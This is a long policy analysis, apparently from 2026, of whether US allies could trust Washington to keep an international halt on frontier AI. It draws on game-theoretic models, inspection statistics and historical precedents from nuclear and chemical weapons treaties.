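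Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was responsible for such evaluations. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw Fable 5.

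Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Caution is more likely to have been the main motive, because the request to OpenAI followed two weeks later and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government in June.

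Even a cautious government could have treated its allies better. Anthropic could not quickly separate British users of Fable 5 from Russian ones, but Mythos 5 had only a few users, and the company knew who they were. When Lutnick wrote a list of approved organisations on 26 June, he could have included some from allied countries. Perhaps officials needed longer to vet foreign organisations, but the list still had no foreign names two weeks after the emergency began.

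The delay also harmed security. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that defenders have a short time to repair their systems before China builds a similar model. He cites estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. A European electricity company that could not search its software for flaws in June lost some of that time.

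### What allied leaders said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June while visiting Ireland, the day before the G7 summit began in France. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", he said, as quoted in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). In his view, the mistake would be to accept such dependence and not look for other suppliers.

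European officials were angrier. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that safety measures should not discriminate against trusted partners and that the affair showed why Europe needed more technology of its own. Bertuzzi (2026) adds in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the order arrived just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Less than a year earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had promised to ensure that allies built on American technology.

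President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, but argued that both sides would gain if Europe could use them.

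At the summit, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron warned nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could turn it off at any moment. That gives the United States a commercial reason to keep supplying its allies with the models its companies want to sell, but it wouldn't deter an intelligence agency from keeping a model to itself, because the agency would lose no customers by doing so.

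The question was still open when NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European allies as frustrated by Washington's changes of course, but expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, called on NATO to adapt and argued that allies could use the new tools as well as their enemies could, if they moved first. The allies were asking for more American AI while also planning to depend on it less.

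### The August letter

A leaked draft letter suggested that Washington wanted its partners to commit themselves further. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted it for 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft told these countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Countries that joined China's scheme would lose their place in Pax Silica and the investment opportunities that go with it.

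The threat would have changed little for the closest allies. Japan, South Korea and Australia were already among the roughly two dozen members of Pax Silica, and only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups. The draft also concerned membership of international initiatives, so a country could presumably obey it and still use Chinese models. But the threat came two months after Carney warned against having only one option, and it showed that Washington wanted to narrow its partners' choices while keeping the power to cut off their supply.

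The letter would also be hard to reconcile with a halt led jointly by the United States and China, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Allies would have to work with Chinese officials in a shared institution, perhaps within a few years of being told to keep out of Chinese ones. Washington would presumably make an exception if it agreed to such a halt, but a country that had broken off its AI contacts with China would have fewer independent sources of information about whether either power was complying.

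### What the episode suggests about a halt

The June 2026 cut-off gives allies little reason to think the United States is more likely to cheat on a halt. A government that sincerely feared cyberattacks might have done the same, and withdrawing a popular product would not have helped a government that planned to cheat later.

However, the government's letter was confidential, and it became public because Anthropic disclosed it the same day and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The cut-off could hardly have stayed secret, because Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. If the government had sent a similar letter about an unreleased model, customers would not have noticed.

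The speed of the cut-off is partly reassuring, because it showed that an American government that wanted to enforce a halt could make a leading company withdraw a model in an evening. But the order controlled who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Export law deals with what foreigners receive, so Congress would probably have to pass a different law to stop training inside the United States.

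Allies might also fear that Washington would pressure a company to help it cheat. An export order can stop a company from sharing a model but cannot make it build one, while informal pressure is more flexible. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for releasing new models, and OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without an order. In a halt, an official might quietly ask a company to leave a model out of its declaration to inspectors. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which shows that a company can say no, but it then lost its government customers.

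The most lasting consequence may be that Washington now sees new models before its allies do. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the June order made no exception for it. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. It announced no matching commitment to allied governments. American agencies were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and espionage, and the June order did not bar them from using it. If a halt began under these arrangements, the United States would probably know which powerful models its companies had not released, but Britain or Japan would have to ask.

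## When would doubt about the United States lead an ally to leave?

An ally that has to ask Washington about unreleased models will sometimes doubt the answer, but it has good reason to leave a halt only when the risk of American cheating outweighs what it gains from a halt that works. With the illustrative figures used here, that happens once the ally puts the chance of cheating above 20%. Good inspections could keep its estimate well below that, but weak ones might not. Allies that depend on American protection would put up with more doubt, but they could still damage the halt without leaving it.

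### The limit of an ally's patience

Game theorists call this kind of choice an assurance problem. Each country would rather stop if the others stop, but fears being the only one that did. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A government that seriously believed superintelligence could kill everyone would not want to cheat on a halt that others were keeping. It would only need enough confidence that they were keeping it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes this point about the two rivals, and it applies to allies too.

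Suppose a kept halt is worth B to the ally, staying while the United States cheats costs it L, and leaving is worth zero. If p is the ally's estimate of the chance that the United States is cheating, the expected value of staying is (1 − p)B − pL. The ally should therefore stay as long as

p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 4, the limit is 20%, so the ally should leave if the chance of cheating is higher than that. The limit would be 50% if L were 1, and 10% if L were 9. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effects agrees with earlier work. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) found that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

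L includes only losses the ally could avoid by leaving. If a secret American project ended with people losing control of AI, Germany would suffer the disaster whether or not it was still in the halt. L therefore consists mainly of what the ally gave up to take part, such as its laboratories, its best researchers and years of progress. Likewise, B includes only benefits the ally would lose by leaving. If Portugal left, the halt would probably survive and still make Portugal safer, so its B would be small, and its L would be small too. France, where Mistral builds large models, would have more to lose whether it stayed or left.

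### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose the ally starts with an estimate of 30% that the United States would cheat, which is above its limit. Out of 100 imaginary American governments, 30 would cheat. Inspections that catch cheating 80% of the time each year would expose 24 of them. The other six would be among the 76 governments with clean reports, so one clean year would lower the ally's estimate to about 8%. Inspections that catch cheating only 30% of the time would expose nine and leave 21 among the 91 governments with clean reports, which would lower the estimate only to about 23%. That is still above the ally's limit, and it would take a second clean year to bring the estimate down to 17%.

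This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If d is the chance that a year's inspections would catch cheating, the estimate after a clean year is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The second-year calculation assumes that inspectors get a new chance to find a hidden project. If the United States had hidden one somewhere inspectors never visited, ten years of finding nothing would reassure an ally little more than one year would.

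Inspectors also make mistakes. They might find unexplained chips or a suspicious power bill at a site where nobody has broken the rules. The table adds a 10% chance of such a false alarm in any year when the United States is honest.

| Chance of catching cheating in a year | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Estimate after a clean year | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
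| 30% | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 9% | 77% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 56% |

False alarms barely change how much a clean year reassures an ally, but they can make it leave an honest partner. After one clean year under the better inspections, a single alarm would raise the ally's estimate from 9% to 43%, more than twice its limit. An honest United States would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. A clean follow-up inspection, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would bring the estimate back down to about 14%. A halt agreement would therefore need a quick way to investigate alarms before anyone acted on them.

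Inspections also reduce what the ally stands to lose, because it can leave once they expose cheating. Suppose the halt is meant to last ten years, the loss of 4 builds up evenly, and inspectors report at the end of each year. If each inspection has an 80% chance of catching cheating, the cheating lasts 1.25 years on average and the ally loses 0.5 instead of 4. The ally's limit for the chance of cheating then rises from 20% to 67%. Even the weaker inspections raise it to 44%. On these assumptions, an ally that puts the chance of cheating at 30% should join, and leave if inspectors catch the United States cheating.

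However, the loss may not build evenly. The fast training run described earlier would take 100,000 chips about five months. If the resulting model gave the United States a lasting lead, the ally would have suffered nearly all of the loss before the first annual report, and its limit would be back near 20%. An ally worried about such a project would have good reason to ask for monthly reports.

A change of government in Washington would also affect the ally's estimate of the chance that the United States is cheating. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that an honest American government gives way to one that cheats. After many clean years, the ally's estimate would settle at about 1% under the better inspections, but would never fall below about 12% under the weaker ones. Past inspections show little about what the next president intends, so inspections would have to continue for as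 long as the halt did.

### Can Washington earn trust in other ways?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In Kydd's model, a state that only wants security does not know whether its partner wants the same or is waiting to take advantage. It cooperates if its trust is high enough, which is the same kind of limit as the 20% in the example. In the model, a powerful state can lead a coalition into cooperation only if the other members trust it enough.

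A state can build trust through gestures that an untrustworthy state would not risk. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew forces from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to expand would hardly have done that, and even very suspicious Western observers eventually changed their minds.

Some realist scholars reply that states can never safely assume the best about one another, so even two peaceful states will compete. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction of effects. This is evidence that gestures that require sacrifice can build trust, although laboratory subjects risk much less than governments do.

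An honest American government would struggle to find a gesture that a cheating one would not also make. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States is cheating, and Washington then publicly dismantles a large data centre. If 90% of honest governments and 60% of cheating ones would do this, the ally's estimate falls only to 22%. If just 10% of cheating governments would do it, the estimate falls to about 5%. The first case seems more realistic, because a government with another 100,000 chips hidden elsewhere could easily do without one data centre.

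*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a promise believable. They can sink costs by spending money or effort now, as when a country mobilises troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break the promise, for example by making it in front of voters. In the model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon noted as a puzzle.

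Expensive gestures of good faith, or "sinking costs", would do little to reassure an ally in a halt. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They explain that an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being trusted, so it will spend at least as much to look peaceful. Likewise, an American government that was cheating on a halt would gain most if its allies kept their laboratories closed, so it would willingly make such gestures to persuade them to do so.

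Tying hands has a different weakness, because a leader is punished only if someone discovers the cheating. If a president would lose ten units of political support for breaking the promise, but the chance of discovery is only 30%, the expected loss is three units. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seems to benefit. Voters might be more loyal to Britain or Japan, but probably less so if breaking the promise had given the United States a huge advantage.

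*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two methods. Instalment costs are those a government commits itself to paying in the future, whatever it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers two examples, sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs are paid at once, but a government can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four methods made promises more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

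The United States could create a reducible cost by placing assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. Patell and Guest discuss such a scheme for adversaries but warn that the gains from dominating the world with AI may exceed any sum a state could afford to put up. Foreign holders would also need to be able to keep the assets from the United States even if it had become far more powerful than they were.

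Companies' behaviour could give an ally some evidence that a government cannot easily fake. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that firms under intense competition can reveal whether a leader means to cooperate, because they make expensive changes when they expect cooperation. If the American halt were real, chip companies would cancel factories and AI companies would dismiss training teams, and an ally could watch for both. But the ally would learn little about a secret project that used chips already in place, since most companies would not know about the project.

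Accepting inspections is a better signal than any of these because it is riskier for a government that is cheating. Any government that accepts them exposes some secrets and suffers some inconvenience, but a cheating government also risks being caught. An American offer of unusually wide access would therefore lower the ally's estimate of the chance that the United States is cheating, even before the inspectors arrived.

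### Inspections can reveal too much

Honest governments often refuse inspections even when they would gain from them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a conflict between two requirements. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the other side can exploit it (the security requirement). Sometimes no inspection can meet both requirements, and then the states make no deal even though each would be better off with one.

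How much transparency a deal needs depends on how fast cheating can succeed. In a simplified form of Coe and Vaynman's model, which treats future gains as worth as much as present ones, inspections deter a state from cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the state loses if the deal collapses, G is what successful cheating brings compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 1, G is 4 and k is 0.1, inspectors must catch at least 22% of failed attempts when cheating has a 10% chance of success, and about 63% when it has a 20% chance. Better AI research methods would raise λ, so inspections that were good enough at the start of a halt might not stay that way.

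Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the security problem, states could always make a deal by opening up further, however tempting it was to cheat. They found that security concerns repeatedly prevented such deals. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking them would have required inspections inside each country.

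Britain refused those inspections partly because ministers feared that inspectors would reveal "the nakedness of the land" and that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help if Germany attacked. Britain had made that promise in the Treaty of Locarno, but its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. In an AI halt, the United States might likewise refuse to open a laboratory because doing so would reveal that American cyber defences were weak. An ally that saw only the refusal could easily suspect something worse, such as secret AI development.

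Coe and Vaynman describe a disastrous mistake of this kind. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors mainly because Saddam Hussein feared they would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq did not have, and the United States invaded in 2003.

An ally should therefore ask how often an honest government would refuse the same request. Suppose 60% of honest American governments would keep inspectors out of a nuclear weapons laboratory, compared with 90% of cheating ones. A refusal would raise the ally's estimate of the chance of cheating from 8% to only about 11.5%. If honest governments almost always opened ordinary commercial data centres, a refusal there would be much more alarming.

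The conflict between transparency and security should be milder in an AI halt than in most arms control. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in open societies where private companies own the relevant sites, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Allies are also unlikely to use what they learn to attack the United States. But they might pass secrets to their own companies or lose them to Chinese spies, and the United States would find it hardest to open the sites where allies most suspected a hidden project.

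### What a doubting ally can do

An ally that doubts the United States can ask for more access, keep some AI capability of its own, stop enforcing the halt or leave it. It would fear a form of what Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, calls abandonment, which includes a partner breaking a specific obligation even if the alliance survives. An ally also fears entrapment, or being dragged into its partner's conflicts. In a halt, it might have to support sanctions or even force against a country accused of secret training, while wondering whether the United States was doing the same.

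The easiest response for a doubtful ally is to ask for more access. Snyder argued that NATO members could quarrel during the Cold War partly because the superpower rivalry gave them little prospect of changing sides. If the rivalry with China has the same effect today, Germany or Japan could complain loudly without ending its alliance with the United States. Snyder also observed that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Washington might therefore be tempted to leave inspection rights vague, which would add to the allies' doubts. Allies would have the best chance of getting firm rights before they joined the halt.

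An ally can also hedge by keeping a small research team, trained staff and a store of monitored chips. This reduces L, because the ally could restart its own work sooner if the Americans cheated. If L fell from 4 to 2, the ally's limit would rise from 20% to 33%, so a lawful hedge could keep it in the halt. Time might also help. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, writes that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and methods improve. A halt would slow that fall in cost but probably not reverse it.

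Hedging becomes dangerous when it breaks the rules. If Britain secretly tested banned training methods in case the United States was cheating, it would be guilty of secret continuation too. American inspectors who found the work might reasonably conclude that Britain had never meant to stop, and each government would then have more reason to distrust the other.

An ally that doubted the United States could stay in the halt but enforce it less strictly, which would be harder to notice than leaving. It could take longer to investigate chip smuggling, give customs officers other priorities or share less intelligence. It would not need a vote in parliament or a public accusation against Washington, and it could reverse course if its doubts faded. This seems more likely than leaving, but no comparable halt exists to test that guess against.

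Leaving openly is the most drastic option. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so Japan or South Korea would have to announce its distrust a year before it was free to act on it, and would face pressure from both the United States and China in the meantime.

One departure could cause others. Suppose an ally estimates the chance of cheating at 18%, just below its limit of 20%. If another important member leaves, reducing the halt's value to 0.75 for those who remain, the limit falls to about 16%, and the ally should leave too, although it has learned nothing new about the United States. It might also suspect that the departing government's spies had found evidence of cheating, which would raise its estimate just as its limit fell.

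### Would dependence keep allies in the halt?

All this may overstate how free the allies are to leave. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, and many allies rely on American troops and nuclear weapons for their defence. If they could not build frontier AI outside the halt and might lose American protection by leaving, they would probably stay even if they suspected the United States of secretly continuing development.

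The model can include this dependence. If the ally loses F by leaving, for example through weaker military protection, it should stay as long as p < (B + F) / (B + L). With B at 1 and L at 4, an F of 1 doubles the limit to 40%. An F of 4 raises it to 100%, and the ally should stay even if it is certain the United States is cheating.

Experience with arms control offers some support for this view. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States tends to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the negotiating process. The institute considers this a mistake. If a superpower finds it hard to leave an agreement over suspected cheating, a dependent ally would presumably find it harder.

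But American protection may be less reliable if a secret project succeeds, which is the case the ally fears. The United States could become so powerful that it no longer needed German bases or Japanese ports. Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* that states are more likely to break alliances opportunistically after a change in a member's power, political institutions or outside alliances. Democracy and links to other issues make a breach less likely, which is some comfort to America's allies. Even so, an ally that ignored cheating to keep American protection might lose that protection anyway.

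The allies also control exports that a halt would need to restrict. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines contain mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory in AI chips. If these governments stopped restricting exports, countries outside the halt could build their own AI hardware much faster.

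Control over supplies would not stop a hidden American project that already had its chips. The allies could refuse to sell spare parts or new machines, but the existing chips would run for years, and ASML and its suppliers would lose money too. The threat would mainly be to withhold supplies if the halt collapsed, when the United States would want many new chips quickly. It would be much more credible if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea made it together. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of action by cooperating.

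The United States would also need help with the computers outside its borders. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of AI computing power was in neither the United States nor China at the end of 2025. That is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, 36 times what the fast training run in the example would use. Much of it was in countries whose officials would have to inspect it. Allies that inspected half-heartedly could therefore leave large gaps in the halt while remaining members in good standing.

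A rival could use the allies' doubts to break up the alliance. The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* recalls that the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu recommended breaking up an enemy's alliances because isolated opponents are easier to defeat. China or Russia could leak or forge evidence of a secret American project.

Such evidence would have to be stronger if the inspections were better. After one clean year under inspections that catch cheating 80% of the time, the ally puts the chance that the United States is cheating at 8%. A leaked document would push that estimate past 20% only if the document were nearly three times as likely to appear when the United States was cheating as when it was not. After two clean years under the 30% inspections, the estimate is 17%, and a document only 1.2 times as likely to appear when the United States was cheating would be enough. A mediocre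 forgery might meet that standard, and the allies would have few facts of their own to refute it.

China would not always want to split the coalition. If it stayed outside a halt by the United States and its allies, it would catch up for as long as they really stopped, so it might prefer the allies to keep trusting Washington. It would have more reason to spread doubt if it had joined the halt and wanted an excuse to leave, or if it cared more about separating Japan from the United States than about the AI race. To counter such doubt, an American government that was keeping its promise would need evidence its allies could check for themselves.

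## What did the United States open to inspectors in earlier treaties, and what did it keep closed?

The United States has opened civil nuclear plants, missile bases and chemical weapons sites to foreign inspectors, but it has usually kept the right to refuse them access to other places that matter to its security. The closest precedent for reassuring allies dates from 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept nuclear inspections in the United States. West Germany, Italy and Japan had been complaining that a new treaty would impose such inspections on them but not on the Americans. The offer helped to win them over, but it addressed unequal burdens, and the resulting agreement could not have shown whether secret military work had stopped.

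### The allies' complaint

In 1967 American and Soviet diplomats were drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Every other member would promise never to acquire any and would open its civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's checks, known as safeguards, combine records of nuclear material with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. They are meant to reveal whether anyone has taken uranium or plutonium to make weapons.

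Industrial allies expected the checks to put their companies at a disadvantage. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they worried that inspections would interrupt work and that inspectors would see trade secrets. American competitors would face neither problem. In *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fisher suggested to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that an American offer to accept safeguards would ease some of these fears.

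The U.S. State Department (2018) has released a formerly classified history of the negotiations that records the objections. In September 1967 Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told American officials that Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also feared that France, which did not intend to sign, would attract nuclear investment by escaping controls. Japan's ambassador in Geneva reported that Japanese industry disliked the agency's existing rules.

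The European allies also objected to being inspected twice, and no American offer could remove that objection. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation. They wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's work instead of repeating it, but Soviet negotiators called that self-inspection.

### How much Johnson's offer achieved

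On 2 December 1967 Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once the treaty's inspections began. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, explained that Johnson had wanted to show safeguards would not harm any nation commercially.

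President Giuseppe Saragat of Italy welcomed the speech immediately, and the West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, saw it as "a significant step" towards controls that would bind both sides equally. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in persuading key industrial countries to accept the treaty.

The diplomatic record suggests a smaller effect. Allied diplomats already knew that an offer was likely. In September the German ambassador to NATO had mentioned an Anglo-American offer as a point in favour of the American draft, and Canada had said it would reconsider its objections if the two governments made the promise publicly. Four days after Johnson's speech, NATO was still deadlocked over three possible wordings of the inspection article. West Germany preferred one but wanted further assurances, including that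 safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. Italy could not support any of the three. Canada, Denmark and Norway had already said before Johnson spoke that they would accept all three.

The American arms control agency thought most of the trouble with allies came from the treaty's basic ban on spreading nuclear weapons and its indefinite duration, rather than from inspections. Later events also suggest that the offer was only part of what brought allies into the treaty. Euratom reached its own agreement with the IAEA in 1973. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976.

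The American safeguards agreement came into force in December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech, so all three allies had joined before the IAEA inspected any American plant under it. They were relying on a promise, but they risked little. If the United States had broken it, their nuclear companies would have been at some disadvantage, but their countries would have been no less safe. An ally that closed its AI laboratories relying on an American promise would be risking much more.

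### What the agreement allows

In 1970 and 1971 nearly 50 governments worked out how the treaty's inspections would run. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear members together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only for American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. If these governments had been worried about hidden military work, they would have wanted inspectors to inspect very different sites.

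Under the agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/288, the United States gives the agency a list of eligible plants and the agency chooses which to inspect. A chosen plant supplies its design, keeps accounts of its nuclear material and receives inspectors under the same procedures as a similar plant in Germany or Japan. A separate protocol lets the agency require designs and accounts from other plants on the list without routinely inspecting them.

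The agency may choose any plant on the list, as long as it doesn't discriminate between competing American firms. But the US government alone decides what goes on the list. It can remove a plant that takes on work of direct national security significance, and move nuclear material from an inspected plant to anywhere else, including a weapons factory.

| | Countries without nuclear weapons | United States |
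|---|---|---|
| Civil plants open to inspection | All | Those the government lists |
| Moving nuclear material into weapons | Forbidden | Allowed |
| What the agency's yearly finding covers | At least all declared nuclear material | Material at the plants it selected |

For 2024, the IAEA reported on material "in selected facilities" in the five nuclear-armed members. It concluded that the material either remained in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States could therefore take plutonium out of an inspected store and put it in a bomb without the IAEA reporting a violation.

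### One plant in nearly 300

The agency began inspections in 1981 at two power reactors and a factory that made reactor fuel. Until 1988 it changed plants about every two years. Its most delicate task was at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the Energy Department was building a plant with gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. From 1983 to 1985 inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The United States was therefore willing to show foreigners some very sensitive technology, as long as the plant was civilian.

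From 1990 to 1993 the IAEA selected no American plants for inspection because it was short of money, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by DTIRP, the Pentagon programme that prepares American sites for inspections. President Clinton then offered to place nuclear material the armed forces no longer needed under safeguards, and the United States reimbursed the agency for the inspections. This was the closest the arrangement came to showing military restraint. Inspectors could confirm that certain uranium and plutonium stayed in storage, but they learned nothing about the much larger amount the United States had kept for its weapons.

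By December 2020 the list contained close to 300 plants, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them for inspection in 40 years and was still visiting only one, a government plutonium vault at Savannah River, South Carolina. Four company plants were sending it accounts of their nuclear material. No American company was then undergoing the routine inspections that Johnson had promised to share with the allies.

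Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, attributes the small number of inspections mainly to cost and lack of benefit. The United States may lawfully make nuclear weapons, so confirming that one more reactor is peaceful adds almost nothing to anyone's security. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, the agency added inspections in nuclear-armed states only if they had a specific benefit or a member state was willing to pay for them. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that inspecting about 875 locations in eight nuclear-armed countries would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the agency's entire inspection workload at the time.

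Some governments still objected to the unequal treatment. At an IAEA board meeting in June 2013, one member urged the nuclear-armed states to open more of their plants to inspectors, particularly those that enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Hibbs thought this would reduce the resentment somewhat but probably not win support for other arms control measures from the countries that mattered most.

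An AI halt could not save money by leaving the United States mostly uninspected, because most of the world's AI chips are there.

### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to build nuclear weapons in secret, partly at a site where the IAEA was already inspecting declared buildings. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which helps it look for secret work as well as check what states have declared. States that accept the protocol report much more about their nuclear industry and research, and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material.

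The United States signed its own version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977* lists the protocol as an addition to the original safeguards agreement. The US protocol follows the standard text closely but excludes any case where inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. The United States decides what falls under the exclusion and may also restrict what inspectors see during visits it allows.

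This exclusion was reasonable because the NPT lets the United States run a nuclear weapons programme, so inspectors had no illegal American bomb to look for. The United States accepted the protocol mainly to encourage other countries to do the same, and Johnson had made the original offer for a similar reason.

### Why the same exclusion would ruin an AI halt

According to the preamble to the 1977 agreement, the United States wanted to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a "commercial disadvantage". The preamble distinguishes this purpose from that of the agreements with non-nuclear states, which is to verify that those states are not making weapons. Excluding military sites did not defeat the American agreement's purpose, because the allies' companies were competing with American reactor and fuel companies, not American weapons laboratories.

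A halt would ban the same AI work for everyone, including the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. Suppose Washington copied Johnson's offer and opened the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but left out the National Security Agency's centre in Utah and the computers at the weapons laboratories. Inspectors could inspect every listed site perfectly and still have no chance of finding a project in Utah.

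The right to remove sites from the list would also let the government close a data centre to inspectors, without breaking the agreement, if a company took on classified work there. The allies would at least notice that the site had left the list, and if it held 100,000 chips, they would have good reason to treat its removal as a warning sign.

In 1967 Farley, a US deputy assistant secretary of state, wanted to replace the NPT's inspection article with a recommendation. He argued that safeguards gave only "marginal additional assurance", because they covered declared plants and would not work against deliberate secret activity. The arms control agency replied that countries would seek nuclear weapons if they suspected their rivals of doing so. The agency added that Egypt, for example, would continue to suspect Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli plants.

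The agency won the argument, but Iraq later proved Farley right about secret work. His objection would be even more serious in an AI halt if inspectors could visit only the data centres that Washington chose to list. The country with the most computing power would then decide which sites inspectors could not check for forbidden training.

### Chemical weapons and the president's right to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer test of what the United States would accept in a halt. It bans the weapons for every member, so inspectors have to examine military sites. The United States opened its declared chemical weapons stores to them and let them monitor the destruction of the stockpile. Routine inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000, three years after the convention came into force, because Congress and the executive branch were late with the necessary laws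 and regulations.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, in which one member can demand an inspection of any place in another. The host may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse the visit. In October 1998, however, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Such a refusal would be legal in the United States but could still violate the convention, because a country cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

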